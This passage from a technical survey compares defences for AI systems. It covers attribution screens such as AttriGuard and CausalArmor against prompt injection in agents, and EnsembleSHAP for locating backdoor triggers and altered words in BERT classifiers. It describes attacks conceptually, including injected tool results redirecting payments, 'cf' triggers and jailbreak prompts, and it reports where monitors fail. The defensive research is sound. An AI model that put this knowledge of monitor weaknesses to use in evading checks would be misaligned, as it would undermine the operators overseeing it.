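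Explaining a random sample of the unflagged answers helps little when bad answers are rare. With 40 bad answers among 99,000, the operator would have to explain about 1,700 answers, using 1.7 million calls, for an even chance of finding one bad answer. Because of false agreement, the missed cases will also tend to be attacks that work on both models.

A second lightweight screen with a different weakness is a better use of calls. For instance, the operator could measure how probable each answer is without the retrieved documents. This screen adds 100,000 calls, plus 1,000 for each additional answer it flags.

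A strict second stage doesn't make up for a poor first one. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that reruns the agent on a version of the documents with any instructions weakened. If the agent still proposes much the same tool call, the call goes ahead. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this defence on pairs of actions, one authorised by the user and one not. The defence automatically passed 57.5% of the unauthorised actions and 29.2% of the authorised ones. The rest went to a later review.

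The published rates imply that this review blocked about 85% of the unauthorised actions it received and 67% of the authorised ones. Over both stages, though, AttriGuard blocked 36.3% of the unauthorised actions and 47.1% of the authorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The cases were artificial, so the rates don't predict performance in real use, but they show how the first stage can cancel out the strictness of the second.

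### Attribution as the screen

Attribution can also come first when there are only a few parts to score. CausalArmor needs one run per tool result plus two more, all in a single batch on a small model. It calls the cleaning model, which takes more compute, only when a tool result scores higher than the request. AttnTrace's scores can also be used to select a few passages for a detector that does badly on long text.

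The weakness of this arrangement is that legitimate information can also dominate a decision. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice and the agent looks up her account number, the payment depends heavily on the tool that supplied the number. Ahad and colleagues built 24 such cases, each by moving one necessary detail from the user's request to a tool result while leaving the action and its authorisation unchanged. They rebuilt CausalArmor's signal from its published description because the code was not available.

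The signal moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases with both scoring models. On average, it moved further than it did when the action was changed to an unauthorised one, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice. No threshold separated the two well, and one strict enough to avoid every false alarm missed most of the unauthorised actions.

The same pattern appeared in a small set of ordinary benchmark tasks. The user's request outweighed the tool results in 75% of decisions when the user had supplied the necessary detail, but in 17% when the agent had to look it up. Attribution is therefore a reasonable way to choose which actions to examine, but deciding whether the user authorised an action requires a separate check.

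### EnsembleSHAP: word scores from a vote

Some classifiers already run many times on each input as a defence. EnsembleSHAP, by Wang and Jia, computes its word scores from those runs, so it combines a disagreement check with attribution in one system.

The defence classifies a text by voting over random subsets of its words. From a text of d words, the program keeps k words at random, masks the others and runs the base model, an ordinary classifier, to get a label. It repeats this N times and returns the most common label. An attacker who changes a few words affects only the subsets that contain them. In the main text experiments, the program kept 20% of the words and took 1,000 votes.

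Explaining the vote with SHAP could take a million runs, because every changed copy of the text needs its own vote. EnsembleSHAP avoids this by giving word i the score

αᵢ = (1/d) × the share of the subsets containing word i that voted for the winning label.

In the five-word review "cf truly warm funny film", "cf" is a backdoor trigger that makes the base model answer "negative" whenever it is present. There are ten ways to keep three words. The model answers "negative" for the six subsets that include "cf", so negative wins six votes to four. Because all the subsets with "cf" give negative votes, the score for "cf" is 1/5 × 1 = 0.20. Each other word appears in six subsets, three of which also contain "cf", so its score is 1/5 × 0.5 = 0.10. The five scores add up to 0.60, the share of votes for negative.

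EnsembleSHAP gives "warm" a positive score even though the word did nothing to make the review negative, because the method does not satisfy the dummy axiom. Only the order of its scores is therefore informative. Wang and Jia prove that this order matches the order of the vote's Shapley values if the program counts every possible subset. With 1,000 random subsets, each word appears in about 200, and a share near one half has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so words with similar scores may be ranked in the wrong order.

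### The guarantee on locating altered words

An attacker may try to change the label while keeping the altered words ranked low in the explanation. Wang and Jia prove that if changing at most T words changes the vote's label, at least a certain number of those words must be among the e highest-scoring ones.

Suppose 90% of the original text's subsets vote positive and 10% negative. To make negative win, an attacker must switch at least 40% of all subsets. If each subset keeps a fifth of the words, any one word appears in only 20% of subsets, so changing one word isn't enough. With three altered words, about 49% of subsets contain at least one, and roughly four-fifths of those would have to switch. Subsets containing altered words would then vote overwhelmingly for the new label, which moves those words up the ranking.

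The guarantee is stronger when the original vote was one-sided, the subsets are small and the attacker changes few words. It has several limits:

- The calculation uses votes on the original text, which an investigator who has only the altered version cannot run. It is mainly useful for testing a defence in advance.
- It applies only if the attack changed the vote's label and altered no more than T words. The proof covers words changed in place, not inserted ones.
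- The guaranteed number can be zero, and the top e words may include many that nobody altered.
- In practice it is a statistical bound. Wang and Jia used 10,000 votes and a confidence level of 99%.

On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, the explanation listed the top 5% of patches. When an attacker altered up to five patches, the list was guaranteed to include 84% of them on average. For text, the guaranteed share fell as the attacker could change more words and rose as the explanation listed more words.

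### How well EnsembleSHAP performed

Wang and Jia compared EnsembleSHAP with Shapley values and LIME on classifiers built from BERT. For the deletion test, they removed the top-scored 10% of words and counted how often the vote's label changed. For the backdoor test, they inserted "cf" three times in each text and measured how many of the insertions were among the five highest-scoring words. These are the results on IMDb film reviews:

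| Test | EnsembleSHAP | Shapley values | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label changed after deletion, normal reviews | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| Label changed after deletion, backdoored reviews | 81% | 52% | 12% |
| Label changed after deletion, reviews with replaced words | 98% | 85% | 28% |
| Recall of backdoor triggers | 0.892 | 0.491 | 0.037 |

The comparison is unfair because Wang and Jia, to save computation, applied Shapley values and LIME to the base model, while the deletion test measures changes in the vote. A word can matter much more to the base model when it is given the whole review than when it is given a random fifth of it. EnsembleSHAP explained the vote better than these base-model attributions did, but the results don't show whether it would also do better than Shapley values computed on the vote itself. Running KernelSHAP on the vote for a few dozen short texts would settle this,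 and BERT is small enough to make that feasible.

EnsembleSHAP's lead is also smaller against stronger baselines. ContextCite, again applied to the base model, changed the label of 56% of normal IMDb reviews in a separate run, compared with 60% for EnsembleSHAP. Much of EnsembleSHAP's lead over LIME is therefore due to LIME's poor performance.

EnsembleSHAP's advantage over Shapley values in finding triggers was largest on long reviews. On short film comments, recall was 0.975 for EnsembleSHAP and 0.904 for Shapley values. When attackers replaced words instead of inserting a trigger, the two methods performed similarly. In IMDb reviews, the ten words EnsembleSHAP scored highest included 29% of the replaced words, compared with 24% for Shapley values. On the short comments, Shapley values did slightly better (86% against 84%).

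For jailbreaks, the system voted over copies of the prompt with 40% of the words removed, and rejected the prompt if more than a tenth of the copies looked harmful. The attribution methods had to find the words of the harmful request inside the prompt. On prompts ending in a computer-generated string of characters, EnsembleSHAP's recall was 0.584, almost the same as LIME's 0.575 and the Shapley values' 0.571. Its lead was clearer on AutoDAN's readable prompts, where its recall was 0.379 and LIME's was 0.281.

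It would make little sense to adopt the vote just for its word scores, which take almost no extra computation only if the operator already runs the vote. Voting on a fifth of the words had an accuracy of 79.0% on the short comments and 85.5% on IMDb, and it didn't stop determined attackers. The inserted triggers succeeded on 92% of IMDb reviews, and word replacement succeeded on 56%, though it took an average of 14 changed words.

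### Recommended choices by setting

For a closed model behind an API, the cheapest screen is an open verifier that reads each finished answer once. This works better for short factual answers than for summaries or essays, where good answers can differ from one another. To explain a flagged answer, the operator can score the passages with an open model, remove the highest-scoring ones and ask the closed model again. The CausalArmor tests support using an open model as a stand-in for the closed one. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, open models of more than 12 billion parameters gave near-perfect protection, and those above 8 billion caught most attacks. Kim and colleagues advise keeping the choice of stand-in secret or changing it regularly, because an attacker who knows which model is used can tune an attack against it.

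With an open model, the operator can compute an answer's probability directly and read the attention weights, so they have less need to sample thousands of answers. Attention can narrow a long prompt to a few passages, and a deletion test can then confirm which of them caused the answer. Having a model from another source read a sample of the answers is still worthwhile, because a backdoored model's own probabilities may look normal.

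For a text classifier, comparing its output with a second classifier's is a good first check, but the program should compare probabilities as well as labels. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) describes a positive film comment that two classifiers labelled negative after it was altered. Their probabilities still differed enough to reveal the attack. Leave-one-out scores can then locate the suspicious words in flagged texts. Operators can train WDR if they have thousands of altered examples, or use VoteTRANS if they have none. Both methods raise many false alarms on short texts, so a person should review flagged short texts before anyone acts on them.

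A system that reads untrusted documents and takes actions needs a check before each risky action. CausalArmor suits operators who can run a small open model alongside the agent. Against an attacker who could read the conversation and rewrite the agent's database, it cut the attack success rate on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%. AttriGuard needs only the agent's outputs but roughly doubles the number of tokens. When attackers knew the defence and could refine their attacks against it, they succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for the other defences He and colleagues tested this way.

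Neither method shows that the user wanted the action. A separate rule should compare the recipient, amount or file with the user's request, and the system should ask the user when they don't match. If the user tells an agent to carry out whatever a file contains, an attacker who can edit the file can direct the agent without hiding an instruction. AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, excludes such cases from its scope. It also excludes attacks that only change the agent's text, such as a biased review. For those, the operator has to screen the answers and trace the suspicious ones.

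Adding checks can also make an agent much less useful. In tests by Ahad and colleagues, AgentWatcher, a monitor that applies written rules to the most influential text, cut the attack success rate from 16% to zero but reduced the agent's utility from 60% to 28%. An operator should measure both attack success and utility on the system's own tasks before adding another check.
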